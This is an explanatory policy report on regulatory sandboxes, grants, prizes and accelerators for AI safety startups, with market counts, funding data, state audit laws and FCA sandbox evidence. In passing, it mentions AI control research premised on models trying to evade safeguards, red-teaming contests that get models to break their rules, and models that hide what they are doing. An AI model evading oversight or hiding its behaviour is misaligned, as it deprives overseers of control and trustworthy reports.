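# Regulatory sandboxes and competitive funding for AI safety startups: what they deliver

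## AI safety and security startups and the programmes that support them

An AI safety startup is a young company whose founders intend its main product to reduce harm from AI systems. That harm may come from people misusing a system, a system escaping human control, or attackers breaking into one. Governments, charities and investors try to help these companies in four main ways: regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises the trial of a new product; accelerators and incubators, which train and connect founders; competitive grants; and prizes. Those who pay for these programmes want to know about what economists call additionality, which is whether a programme changed what companies built or only helped firms that would have built the same thing anyway.

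### What the companies make

Some of these startups test models. An evaluation company measures what a model can do, and a red team attacks the model to see what a hostile user could get out of it. Gray Swan AI, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University started in Pittsburgh, runs public contests that pay people who get AI models to break their rules.

AI assurance is a wider trade that covers testing, auditing, certifying or monitoring an AI system so that others can judge whether to trust it. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, use a definition in which the assurer checks whether a system does everything its maker claims and nothing it should not, fits the values of the organisation using it, and is legal in that setting. Holistic AI, a London company, audits hiring software for bias, a check that New York City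 requires of employers who use such software. Startups in this trade compete with much older organisations, such as the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the institution's audit service as an example. The service tests algorithms and datasets against technical standards, including an international one for measuring bias.

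An AI system that passed its tests may still misbehave once customers are using it. Luthien, in Seattle, builds software to oversee systems in use. Its work draws on AI control, a research approach based on the assumption that the model itself may try to get round its safeguards. Goodfire, in San Francisco, sells interpretability tools, which engineers use to find and alter the patterns inside a model that lead to an output.

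Hardware companies protect the chips and servers that run AI models. TamperSec is developing a box that fits around existing AI servers, detects nanometre-scale physical changes and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with the machine. Without the key, the machine cannot prove to an outsider that it is intact. That proof would be very important if governments relied on chips to check that others were complying with an AI treaty.

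AI-driven cyber defence uses AI to protect ordinary software. AISLE, for instance, uses AI to search widely used programs for security flaws and propose repairs. This work has little to do with making AI models behave well, but it belongs in the field because attackers can use AI too.

Buyers often cannot tell what a supplier is offering. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides what assurance firms sell into technical tools for assessing a system and a second group made up of advice, training and procedures. It cites research by UK regulators, who found that larger providers tend to audit a system over its whole life, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off reviews of how a client governs its AI. Karner and colleagues, who interviewed officials and suppliers in defence, security and policing,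 list confusion over what is on offer as one of the barriers to demand.

### Hard cases

Nobody has agreed where the field ends. Take compliance software. Credo AI sells a product with which a company keeps a register of its AI systems and checks them against laws and standards. That may force the company to look at a risk it had ignored, or it may produce tidy records about a system that nobody has tested. There is some reason to worry about the second outcome. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report according to which more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mention, recommend or incorporate faulty metrics that could lead to harm. The figure is looser than it looks, since a tool that merely mentions a bad metric counts the same as one that depends on it. (By 2025 the government was citing it for tools that "may utilise" such metrics, which is a somewhat stronger claim.)

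Evaluation companies raise a different difficulty because their products can also help make models more capable. An evaluation is a set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, needs the same two things, so a developer who buys a difficult test can use it to find out whether a model is dangerous or to make the next model better at the tasks. Patronus AI began with software that checks language models for errors and now also sells simulated environments in which developers train AI agents. Whether these environments make the world safer depends largely on how customers use them, and a small supplier has limited control over that.

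Companies that automate safety research are in a similar position. One founder who went through Catalyze, a London incubator, is building AI agents to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He plans to keep part of the system private, partly because it could be misused and partly to protect his commercial lead. Another company in the same group records brain activity in mice, hoping to eventually emulate whole brains in software. Its founders see this as a way of preserving human agency, though an outside assessor might reasonably call it neuroscience.

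Several of the young organisations in that group do much the same work as the commercial ones but expected to become non-profits, which official counts of the sector leave out.

A test based on a company's main product settles some of these cases, excluding a large consultancy with a small AI audit team and including TamperSec. It does not settle whether Patronus AI qualifies, or whether compliance software reduces any harm, which is the most important question about such software. A funder who defines the field broadly can report many more supported companies than one who defines it narrowly, even if both have supported the same work.

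### Four ways to support a company

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises a firm's trial of a new product for a limited time, with guidance and sometimes relief from rules. The UK's financial regulator opened the first in 2015. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of AI sandboxes in five countries, describes how they usually work. A law or a regulator sets up the scheme. Firms apply and explain why they fit, for instance because their technology is mature enough, they work in a field of public interest or they are willing to share what they learn. The regulator admits a small group, often four to twenty firms, and stays in regular contact with them for three months to two years. Afterwards it often writes up the lessons, for the public or for other officials only.

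Sandboxes vary widely in how much legal relief they offer. Utah's AI office can grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which can include exemptions from state rules, a cap on fines, or time to fix a breach before any penalty. The French data protection authority's sandbox mainly offers advice, such as how little personal data a system can use and still work. A company with a waiver in Utah remains liable under Californian and federal law, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the waiver gives only limited certainty to a startup that sells across the United States.

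An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that gives a group of existing startups teaching, contacts and usually money. Many investors who run accelerators take shares in the startups in return. Seldon Lab runs an accelerator for AI safety companies. An incubator starts earlier and helps people form a new organisation, often by matching co-founders, as Catalyze does.

In a competitive grant, assessors rank the applicants and the funder awards money before the work begins, without taking any ownership. The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is an example. In its 2025 roadmap, the government set aside £11 million for new ways of finding and dealing with the risks of highly capable AI systems. With a prize, the funder sets a goal and, after the work is done, pays whoever meets it or comes closest. The UK and US governments ran prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people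 analyse sensitive data without exposing it.

The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, calls for £10 million of early funding for assurance technologies and £50 million for payouts that depend on reaching a set technical goal, in a policy briefing published with the UK Day One Project. The £50 million would also cover milestone payments, which fall between a grant and a prize because the funder pays in stages as the company reaches each goal.

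| Instrument | Who runs it | What the firm receives | What the firm gives up | When money arrives | How the organiser chooses firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator, or a public office with legal powers | Guidance on the rules; sometimes temporary relief from them | Staff time; information about its product | Usually there is none | Application, judged on maturity, public interest and fit with the theme |
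| Accelerator | Investors, charities, universities or public agencies | Teaching, contacts and usually money | Often shares; several months of the founders' attention | Usually at or near the start | Application and interview, one group at a time |
| Incubator | Mostly charities, universities and early investors | Help with finding a co-founder and a plan; introductions to funders | The founders' time; sometimes shares | Often later, from outside funders | Application by individuals or very small teams |
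| Competitive grant | A government agency or a charity | Money for an agreed project | Freedom to change the project at will; time spent on reports; no shares | Before or during the work | Assessors rank written proposals |
| Prize | A government agency, a charity or a company | Money and publicity | The cost of the work, if it loses | After the work | Judges or a test compare results |

When a programme pays strongly affects who can take part. Prizes suit companies with savings or another backer, because they have to pay their engineers for months before the winner is announced. Grants reach poorer firms, but assessors have to choose recipients based on proposals. Sandboxes offer the least to startups that are short of cash, and may be most useful to those whose customers hesitate because they do not know what the law allows.

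### Three meanings of "sandbox"

The term "sandbox" comes from programming, where it means a closed environment in which code can run without affecting anything outside it. Financial regulators then borrowed the term. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) classifies the later schemes by purpose. In a regulatory sandbox, firms and officials work out how the rules apply to a new product. In an operational sandbox, participants get access to shared data to try out new uses for it, and some schemes also provide tools or computing power. Hybrid schemes combine the regulatory and operational types.

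Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox shows how easily the types of programme can be confused. A public regulator and a foundation it owns oversee the sandbox, and the Future of Privacy Forum lists it among regulatory sandboxes. But inside it, model developers, companies that deploy the models and outside testers work from a common catalogue of tests and try to agree on a baseline. As described, this joint testing does not give firms relief from any law.

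The Datasphere Initiative counted 66 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide as of January 2025. Of these, 59 were national, and 31 of the national ones were aimed at AI. The count includes operational and hybrid sandboxes, as well as sandboxes still in preparation, so far fewer than 66 regulators were supervising legal trials at the time.

AI developers also use "sandbox" in the programming sense of an isolated environment, where they run a model so that its actions cannot reach the internet or other machines. Evaluation companies do much of their work in these environments. Startups do not apply to join them and regulators do not supervise trials in them, so this sense is not relevant to what support programmes achieve.

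### How many companies there are

No official body has counted AI safety startups, but the UK government has counted two related groups: firms that sell security for AI systems and firms that sell AI assurance.

The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026*, researched by Ipsos and Perspective Economics, has the newest figures. It lists 111 firms in the UK that clearly sell cyber security for AI systems, compared with 66 a year earlier. Only 32 of the 111 specialise in this work. Those 32 had combined revenue of about £69.4 million and the equivalent of 417 full-time staff, or roughly 13 per firm.

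The researchers used company websites, the official company register and databases of investments and public contracts to list several thousand firms that might sell cyber security of any kind. They then removed firms that turned out not to sell it, had no identifiable revenue or staff in the UK, or looked inactive, as well as charities, universities and unregistered contractors. Of the AI security firms, 57% mention securing models online, 21% mention red-teaming or penetration testing, and 5% mention security for AI agents. These percentages describe what firms advertise, which may differ from what they sell most of.

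Some of the rise from 66 to 111 AI security firms probably comes from a more thorough search. The researchers name better web data as one reason their count of all cyber security firms rose by 20%, and they did extra work this time to find AI security firms. The 111 firms employ about 14,720 people in cyber security roles, 51% more than the previous year's group, but the UK government warns that these are not necessarily new jobs or jobs to do with AI. When a large company adds one AI security service to its website, all its security staff are added to the total.

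The assurance count is larger and older. DSIT put the number of firms supplying AI assurance in the UK at 524, with about 12,572 staff. They break down as follows:

| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell other services | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

Developers may lead the list because they have access to the models, which outside testers can only get with a developer's cooperation. The 84 specialists, most of them small, are the closest match to the startups that support programmes are meant for. A 2023 government study found only 17 specialists. DSIT interprets the difference as rapid growth, but some of it may come from differences in method between the two studies.

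Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* summarises the economic work the consultancy did for the DSIT study. The research contract ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contract register, so the count of 524 firms probably describes the market in early 2024. The trade association techUK still quotes the 2024 value and staffing estimates. The UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 in its foreword but, a page later, gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms", citing the same analysis. The smaller figure may exclude foreign suppliers, but it matches none of the categories in the breakdown.

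Adding the 84 assurance specialists to the 32 AI security specialists could count some firms twice, since a company that red-teams models might appear in both studies. Neither study has a separate category for interpretability tools or tamper-proof hardware. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found 5,862 UK AI companies, so the assurance specialists make up about 1.4% of the industry, allowing for differences in definition. There are so few specialists that evaluators of a programme admitting ten a year will struggle to find ten similar companies outside it for comparison.

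## The argument for public support, and what it must show

The case for spending public or charitable money on AI safety startups rests on five premises:

1. Safety work benefits people who do not pay for it, so markets supply too little of it.
2. Private investors and AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, will not fill the gap.
3. Officials can pick projects that would otherwise not happen.
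4. Firms lack money or legal clarity more than they lack customers or talent.
5. What the firms build lowers the risk from AI.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only a 33% chance. This calculation is too simple, though, because each premise is true of some companies and false of others. A funder has to work out which companies, if any, satisfy all five.

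### Who gains from safety work

A market can supply too little safety testing. In an invented example, a startup offers a developer a safety test for £100,000. The test would save the developer £60,000 in expected lawsuits and lost sales, and would spare everyone else £200,000 in expected harm. It is worth £260,000 in all, but buying it would leave the developer £40,000 worse off, so the startup makes no sale. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. A market can also supply too little research, because once a startup publishes a way to catch a model that hides what it is doing, rivals can copy the method at almost no cost, and the startup earns only part of what its idea is worth.

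In the worst AI accidents, nearly all the harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of an accident that large.

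The best objection to public support is that most of what these startups sell protects the buyer. A bank that pays for a filter to stop its chatbot leaking account details is avoiding its own losses, so it needs no subsidy. Where the harm falls on other people, courts could make the developer pay for it, which would give the developer a financial reason to buy safety tests.

The objection seems right for the bank's filter. It is weaker for harms that are hard to trace to one model or large enough to bankrupt the developer, because a developer has little to fear from a lawsuit if no plaintiff could win it or the developer could not pay the damages. So the premise is strongest for published research methods, tests for loss of control and hardware that could help verify compliance with a treaty, and weakest for software that protects a company's own use of AI.

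Buyers who cannot tell a careful test from a superficial one will not pay extra for the careful one, and its maker may stop offering it. This can happen even when the buyer gets all the benefit. A grant to the maker does not help buyers tell the two apart, so published comparisons of rival testing tools might do more good.

### Where private money goes

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that call themselves AI safety or AI security firms. *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, counts more than $817 million raised in 33 deals from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Five companies took over half of it. Dina (2026) reported in *Schwartz* that Alice, which Anthropic, Google and Cohere already pay to red-team their models, raised $140 million in one round in August 2026, about a sixth of the earlier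 total.

Larger companies have also been buying these startups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists prices and purposes for a group of deals, including these six from 2025:

| Company | Buyer | Reported price | What the buyer wanted it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | $650m | Launching an AI security product |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | $300m–350m | AI governance inside a network security platform |
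| Lakera | Check Point | About $300m | Guardrails for language models and agents in use |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | $260m | Detecting and responding to AI threats |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | About $250m | Monitoring how staff use generative AI |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | $180m | Defences for models while they are answering users |

The six add up to a little under $2 billion, but some of the prices are uncertain. Check Point did not disclose what it paid for Lakera, and the $300 million figure is a press estimate, according to CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025) takes its price for Pangea from a newspaper report. The total also depends on how broadly the field is defined. IAPP's *Recent privacy tech vendor acquisitions may signal renewed investor interest*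 records that Veeam paid $1.73 billion for Securiti AI, which sells privacy and AI governance software. Including that deal would nearly double the total.

Sales like these encourage investors to back the next company. SentinelOne's purchase valued Prompt Security at more than ten times what the startup had raised, based on figures in SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025). Such deals are still a small share of the security industry's acquisitions. Of the 426 security mergers and acquisitions that SecurityWeek tracked in 2025, 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. But the claim that private investors will not fund firms that help businesses use AI securely looks false.

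A defender of public support can answer that these are mostly products for which the externality argument was already weak. Five of the six buyers sell security or networking tools to businesses and wanted something to add to them, and the sixth, F5, is in a similar business. None of the purposes in the table is research into whether a model might deceive its makers. This is a good reply, but it limits the case for support to a smaller field than the one whose funding totals newspapers report. Private investors have also put some money into that smaller field. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that the investors who made more than one deal in 2026 concentrated on evaluation, monitoring and tools for understanding models.

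The age of a company matters too. New Market Pitch found that companies raising money for the first time got only 9.3% of the capital invested in AI safety in the part of 2026 it covered. Later rounds are nearly always larger, so this does not show that new companies are short of money. Fortune's *February was the biggest month in venture history* (2026) reports that seed rounds, which are usually a company's earliest, came to $2.6 billion across all industries in February 2026. That was about 1.4% of all venture funding that month, though a few giant rounds for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic made the share unusually low. Seed funding was also about 11% lower than a year earlier, while total venture funding reached a record, which is better evidence of a shortage. But that fall covers startups of every kind, and investors may have been keener on AI safety than on other fields.

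AI laboratories could fill the gap themselves, either by hiring outside testers, as Alice's customers do, or by buying them. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find weaknesses in AI systems during development, and would build the technology into its platform for running AI agents. Promptfoo had earlier raised $22 million at a valuation of $119 million, according to PitchBook data in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI said it would keep improving the free version of the software, so other developers may still have the tool, but they lose an independent supplier. However much a laboratory spends on testing, it may not provide the public with testers it does not own.

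Crowding out occurs when public money replaces private money that would have been spent anyway. A startup with an investor ready to put in £500,000 may take a £500,000 grant instead, because the founders keep their shares, and the project goes ahead on the same scale as it would have without the grant. Grants can also push up the pay of scarce engineers, so that other employers hire fewer of them. But grants can attract private money too, if investors treat the award as a sign of quality. Economists have measured the net effect mainly for research grants to small firms. In AI safety, crowding out is most likely where investors are already competing for deals, which for now means business security.

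### Whether officials can pick well

A founder who applies for a grant has an incentive to say that the project will fail without it, and officials cannot easily check whether that is true. If three investors have turned the founder down, the project may be one that only the public would pay for, or it may just be a bad project.

Officials' incentives make this harder. Ministers and charity boards like to announce successes, so assessors tend to favour experienced teams with a working prototype and a customer or two. Investors want the same teams, so a fund run this way could have an excellent record and make very little difference.

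Officials are looking for useful work that investors will not fund, so they do not have to be better than investors at predicting which companies will prosper. For example, an investor will turn down a free, open set of tests for dangerous behaviour because nobody will pay for it, which is a good reason for a public funder to consider it. Officials can ask whether the applicant will publish the results, whether it has paying customers for the product, and what it will do if the application fails. They can also accept that some projects will fail, since a funder whose projects all succeed has probably been choosing safe ones.

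Match funding requires a startup to find private money before it can receive public money. This guards against hopeless projects, since somebody else has to believe in them, but it also excludes work that no investor would fund. A funder that relies on the market for proof of quality will often back projects that private investors would have funded anyway.

So the premise is plausible if the funder looks for projects with high public value and low private returns, but doubtful if it ranks applicants by general excellence.

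### Customers created by law

Startups may lack customers, in which case a grant only postpones the problem. On this view, governments should create demand by making AI developers pay for independent checks. Three state laws signed in 2026 test this idea to some extent, although only one of them requires anyone to make a purchase.

Under the text of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly passed, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent third party every year from 1 January 2028 to audit its compliance with the rules on safety frameworks and reporting. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have access to whatever materials it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the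 auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, compares the Illinois audit requirement with the third-party audits in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both laws give auditors a reliable source of work, but the Illinois market will be tiny. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers covered, and few other companies are likely to pass both thresholds. If ten companies did, and each paid $2 million a year for its audit (both figures are invented), the law would create $20 million of work a year, a seventh of what Alice raised in one round.

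Startups may not win much of that work either. The audit covers compliance, including a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and large accounting firms have done similar work for decades. SB 315 requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models, but an accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring a startup as a subcontractor.

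The independence rules exclude some firms. Promptfoo, for example, could not audit OpenAI once OpenAI owned it. A company that regularly sells red-teaming to a laboratory might also find it awkward to audit that laboratory, though the text is unclear on whether an ordinary supply contract counts as a financial interest.

California's SB 813 creates less demand for AI audits than it seems to. It requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require anyone to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still buy an audit in case it is sued, because courts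 can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. Designation could also help a small auditor that customers don't know.

The other Californian law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must pay an annual fee and meet standards of independence, though licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can be exempt from some requirements. A state agency expected an earlier version of the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the whole sum, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could matter a great deal to a small company. The state may well set much lower fees,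 but a law of this kind can burden startups before it brings them any customers.

Demand that depends on a law can also disappear if the law changes. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, and a privacy group complained that the new version removed important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors proposed in November 2026 to let more protective state laws stand. The full text of the proposal had not appeared by the end of that month. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on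 AI Regulation* that, at a discussion a few days later, none of three speakers from state politics, industry and a privacy group expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. The industry speaker added that lawmakers had not yet defined what an AI audit would measure.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own only if the federal regime also requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The White House accord of September 2026 would not qualify because it is voluntary. The companies that signed it have only been asked to use external auditors, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

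For companies that want to be auditors, the main problem seems to be a lack of customers, and a grant can do little more than keep them in business until 2028. Companies that invent new tests are in a different position, because lawmakers can hardly require a test that does not exist, and somebody has to pay for the years of work needed to develop it. A firm date for a future legal duty might persuade private investors to pay, but only if they believe the law will survive. The UK government seems to think money is only part of the answer, since its £11 million assurance fund accompanies work on skills and access to information, according to OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

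Most safety startups probably have bigger problems than unclear law. A company that attacks a model with the developer's permission seldom needs a regulator's approval. Startups that sell to hospitals or banks are the main exception, because those customers worry more about the rules.

### Whether the products lower risk

A programme can create a product that does no good. The tool may not work, or it may work without making the world safer. A developer that has bought a monitoring system may feel able to release a more capable model than it otherwise would, and the extra danger could cancel out the protection. Hard tests can also help developers train more capable models.

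Audits carry a similar risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that under SB 315, developers write their own safety frameworks and auditors confirm that developers have followed them. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. A pass would give outsiders more confidence that the company does what it promises, but they might easily mistake it for proof that the model is safe.

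Supporters can fairly reply that nobody demands proof of lower risk from most research, and that expecting a two-year-old company to show it has prevented a catastrophe is unreasonable. A funder can still ask whether the company's tool finds faults that its makers did not plant, whether developers change anything in response, and whether the tool still works on newer models. There is little reason to fund a tool that fails all three tests, although passing them does not show that it prevents disasters.

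### Measuring what a programme changed

Additionality is the effect of public support on a chosen outcome for a firm, such as the number of safety tools it builds. If Y(1) is the outcome with support and Y(0) is the outcome without it, additionality for that firm is Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe both numbers for the same firm. Programmes therefore tend to compare the average supported firm with the average unsupported one, which gives the wrong answer if the two groups differed from the start. Writing E for an average, the raw gap between them breaks down like this:

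E[Y(1) | supported] − E[Y(0) | unsupported] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | supported] + ( E[Y(0) | supported] − E[Y(0) | unsupported] )

The left-hand side is what the people running a programme can observe. The first term on the right is the average effect on the supported firms. The part in round brackets is selection bias, how much better or worse the supported firms would have done than the others without the programme. The equation follows from subtracting E[Y(0) | supported] from the left-hand side and adding it back.

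Suppose supported firms go on to raise an average of £3 million each and unsupported firms £1 million. If the supported firms would have raised £2.5 million without the programme, it caused only £0.5 million of the £2 million gap, and selection bias explains the rest. If a funder deliberately picks struggling firms, the bias is reversed and can make a useful programme look ineffective. Evaluators can reduce the bias in several ways, such as comparing applicants who narrowly won support with those who narrowly missed it.

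The outcome an evaluator picks also matters, because additionality comes in at least three forms. Additionality in spending is how much more a firm spends on research than it would have without support. If a £500,000 grant raises its research budget by £200,000, the other £300,000 has replaced money the firm would have found elsewhere. Additionality in output is what the firm builds or sells only because of the support. Additionality in direction is a change in the problems it works on.

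One of the three can change without the others. A startup might use a grant to move four engineers from building filters for office chatbots to building tests for loss of control. If its budget and number of products stayed the same, an evaluator who looked only at spending or output would miss the change in the company's work. Another startup might spend the whole grant on extra salespeople for a product it already had. Its spending would rise by the full amount of the grant without adding any safety research.

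For a funder worried about AI risk, direction usually matters most, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Accounts record spending and databases record funding rounds, but an evaluator can judge a change of direction only by knowing what the firm planned before it applied.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a government gives 20 firms £500,000 each, for a total of £10 million. Fourteen of them build a safety tool, so the government announces a cost of about £0.7 million per tool.

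Nine of the 14 tools would have appeared without the grants, so the programme brought about five among the firms it supported. But those firms also hired engineers and won customers that other startups had been counting on, and two unsupported projects closed as a result. Economists call this displacement. The net gain is three tools, at £3.3 million each.

The government gave £4.5 million to nine firms that would have built their tools anyway, £3 million to six firms that built nothing, and only £2.5 million to the five firms that needed the money and used it well. Because of the £4.5 million, private investors who would have funded the first nine firms can now put their money into something else. Some of them may put it into AI safety, but it is hard to find out how much.

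A comparison group can make the estimate worse. Suppose evaluators look at 20 unsupported firms and find that six built a tool, after losing the two displaced projects. Comparing these six with the 14 supported firms that built one suggests a gain of eight tools. Five of the eight are the true effect on the supported firms. One is selection bias, because without the programme the supported firms would have built nine tools and the others eight. The last two are the displaced projects, which the comparison adds to the programme's success when it should subtract them. The equation for the raw gap has no term for this displacement because it assumes that supporting one firm does not affect another.

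Timing also complicates the count. If four of the nine tools that would have appeared anyway would have taken two more years without the grants, the programme deserves some credit for those four, and perhaps a lot in a field where models change every few months.

A small error in estimating how many tools would have appeared anyway can greatly change the cost of each additional tool. If the number is ten rather than nine, the net gain falls to two tools, at £5 million each. If it is 12, the programme has achieved nothing, although the government can still truthfully announce that it supported 14 new safety tools.

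## What regulatory sandboxes have done for financial firms

The most informative evidence on sandboxes comes from the one run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, for companies with new financial products. It is the oldest and has admitted the most companies, and two teams of economists have compared its participants with similar firms outside it. One team found that entering the sandbox helped firms raise money, but the other looked at the same groups of entrants and found no such gain.

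### From application to exit

The FCA announced its sandbox in November 2015 and admitted the first firms a year later. At first it took them in groups, or cohorts, about twice a year. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, describe how the process worked for the first five cohorts:

1. The firm applies, with a plan for testing its product.
2. The FCA checks the application. The product must be a genuine innovation that improves on what is already for sale and benefits UK consumers. The plan must define success and include a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. The firm must also need the FCA's help.
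3. The FCA gives the firm a case officer, who helps it design the test, complete the paperwork and work out which rules apply.
4. The FCA grants a restricted authorisation, which lets the firm trade within the limits of the test.
5. The firm tries the product on a limited number of real customers and reports regularly to the FCA.
6. After six months, the firm submits a final report on the results and its plans, and leaves.

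A firm that wants to continue usually applies for full authorisation. Others agree with the FCA that they do not need it, or rethink their business.

The FCA looks for both well-prepared innovators and firms that need help, so selection bias could make the sandbox look better or worse than it is.

Getting into the FCA's regulatory sandbox has become harder. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) reports 629 applications and 172 acceptances up to the end of 2023, a rate of 27%. In the year to March 2026, the FCA received 142 applications and had accepted 14 when it compiled the figures, though some may still have been awaiting a decision. By then it was taking applications at any time instead of in cohorts. The FCA's *Theme 4* figures count these applications separately from those to its Supercharged Sandbox, which offers computing power for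 testing AI. Even so, AI is now the most common technology among applicants. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that it features in 37% of applications to the regulatory sandbox and a related advice service, up from 31% in 2025.

### The study that found a gain

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reports that firms raised 15% more capital, or about $700,000, in the two years after entering a sandbox, compared with firms that entered later. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Most of the researchers work at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, and their 2020 working paper had already reported these results. The published article adds that participants were more likely than comparable firms to still be in business and that they patented substantially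 more. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services, now cites the funding figures as the finding of an independent study.

The working paper starts with the 118 firms in the first five cohorts, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The authors found 106 of them in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. They excluded eight that were, or belonged to, large or listed companies such as HSBC and Lloyds, as well as firms with missing details, which left 56. For each quarter from the start of 2014 to mid-2019, they recorded whether a firm had raised money and how much.

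Comparing each firm before and after entry would be misleading, because firms tend to raise more as they grow and investors' enthusiasm for financial technology changes from year to year. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (entrants after − entrants before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, firms that enter the sandbox in 2016 go from raising £100,000 a quarter to raising £180,000. Over the same period, firms that will not enter until 2018 go from £90,000 to £150,000. The first group's quarterly funding rose by £80,000 and the second's by £60,000, so the estimated effect of the sandbox is £20,000 a quarter. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their funding would have changed by the same amount without the sandbox. It also assumes that one firm's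 entry does not change what the others raise.

Cornelli and colleagues used two comparison groups. One was firms that entered the sandbox later, which had the advantage of also having been chosen by the FCA. The other was 158 financial technology firms that never entered, matched to 54 sandbox firms by characteristics such as age, industry and location. In the strictest versions of the analysis, the estimates were 15.0% with the first group and 15.1% with the second. In the year before entry, firms showed no sign of pulling ahead of those that would enter later.

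The 50% increase is from a low base. The average firm raised money in 6.1% of quarters, and entering the sandbox added about 3.1 percentage points. If quarters were independent, a firm's chance of raising money within a year would rise from roughly 22% to 32%, which would still be a valuable gain for a young company.

Neither comparison fully accounts for when firms choose to apply. A startup applies when it has a product ready for real customers, which is also when it needs money for a launch and has something to show investors. Firms that enter later may not have reached that point. Some of the jump in funding might therefore have happened without the sandbox, and a flat trend beforehand would not rule this out. The regression also compares later entrants with early ones. If the benefit to early entrants was fading by then, the regression would overstate the benefit to later ones.

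### Publicity, certification or cheaper advice

Investors might favour a sandbox firm for three reasons. They may have heard of it through the publicity. They may treat the FCA's decision to admit the firm as evidence that it is good, which economists call a certification effect. Or the case officer's advice may have reduced the firm's compliance costs and the risk that the regulator will shut down its product.

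Cornelli and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at which firms gained most. Sandbox entry raised funding by about 11% for firms under five years old and only about 4% for older ones. Investors know least about young firms, so if entry acts as a certificate, it should help those firms most. The effect was also about twice as large for venture capital deals as for other deals.

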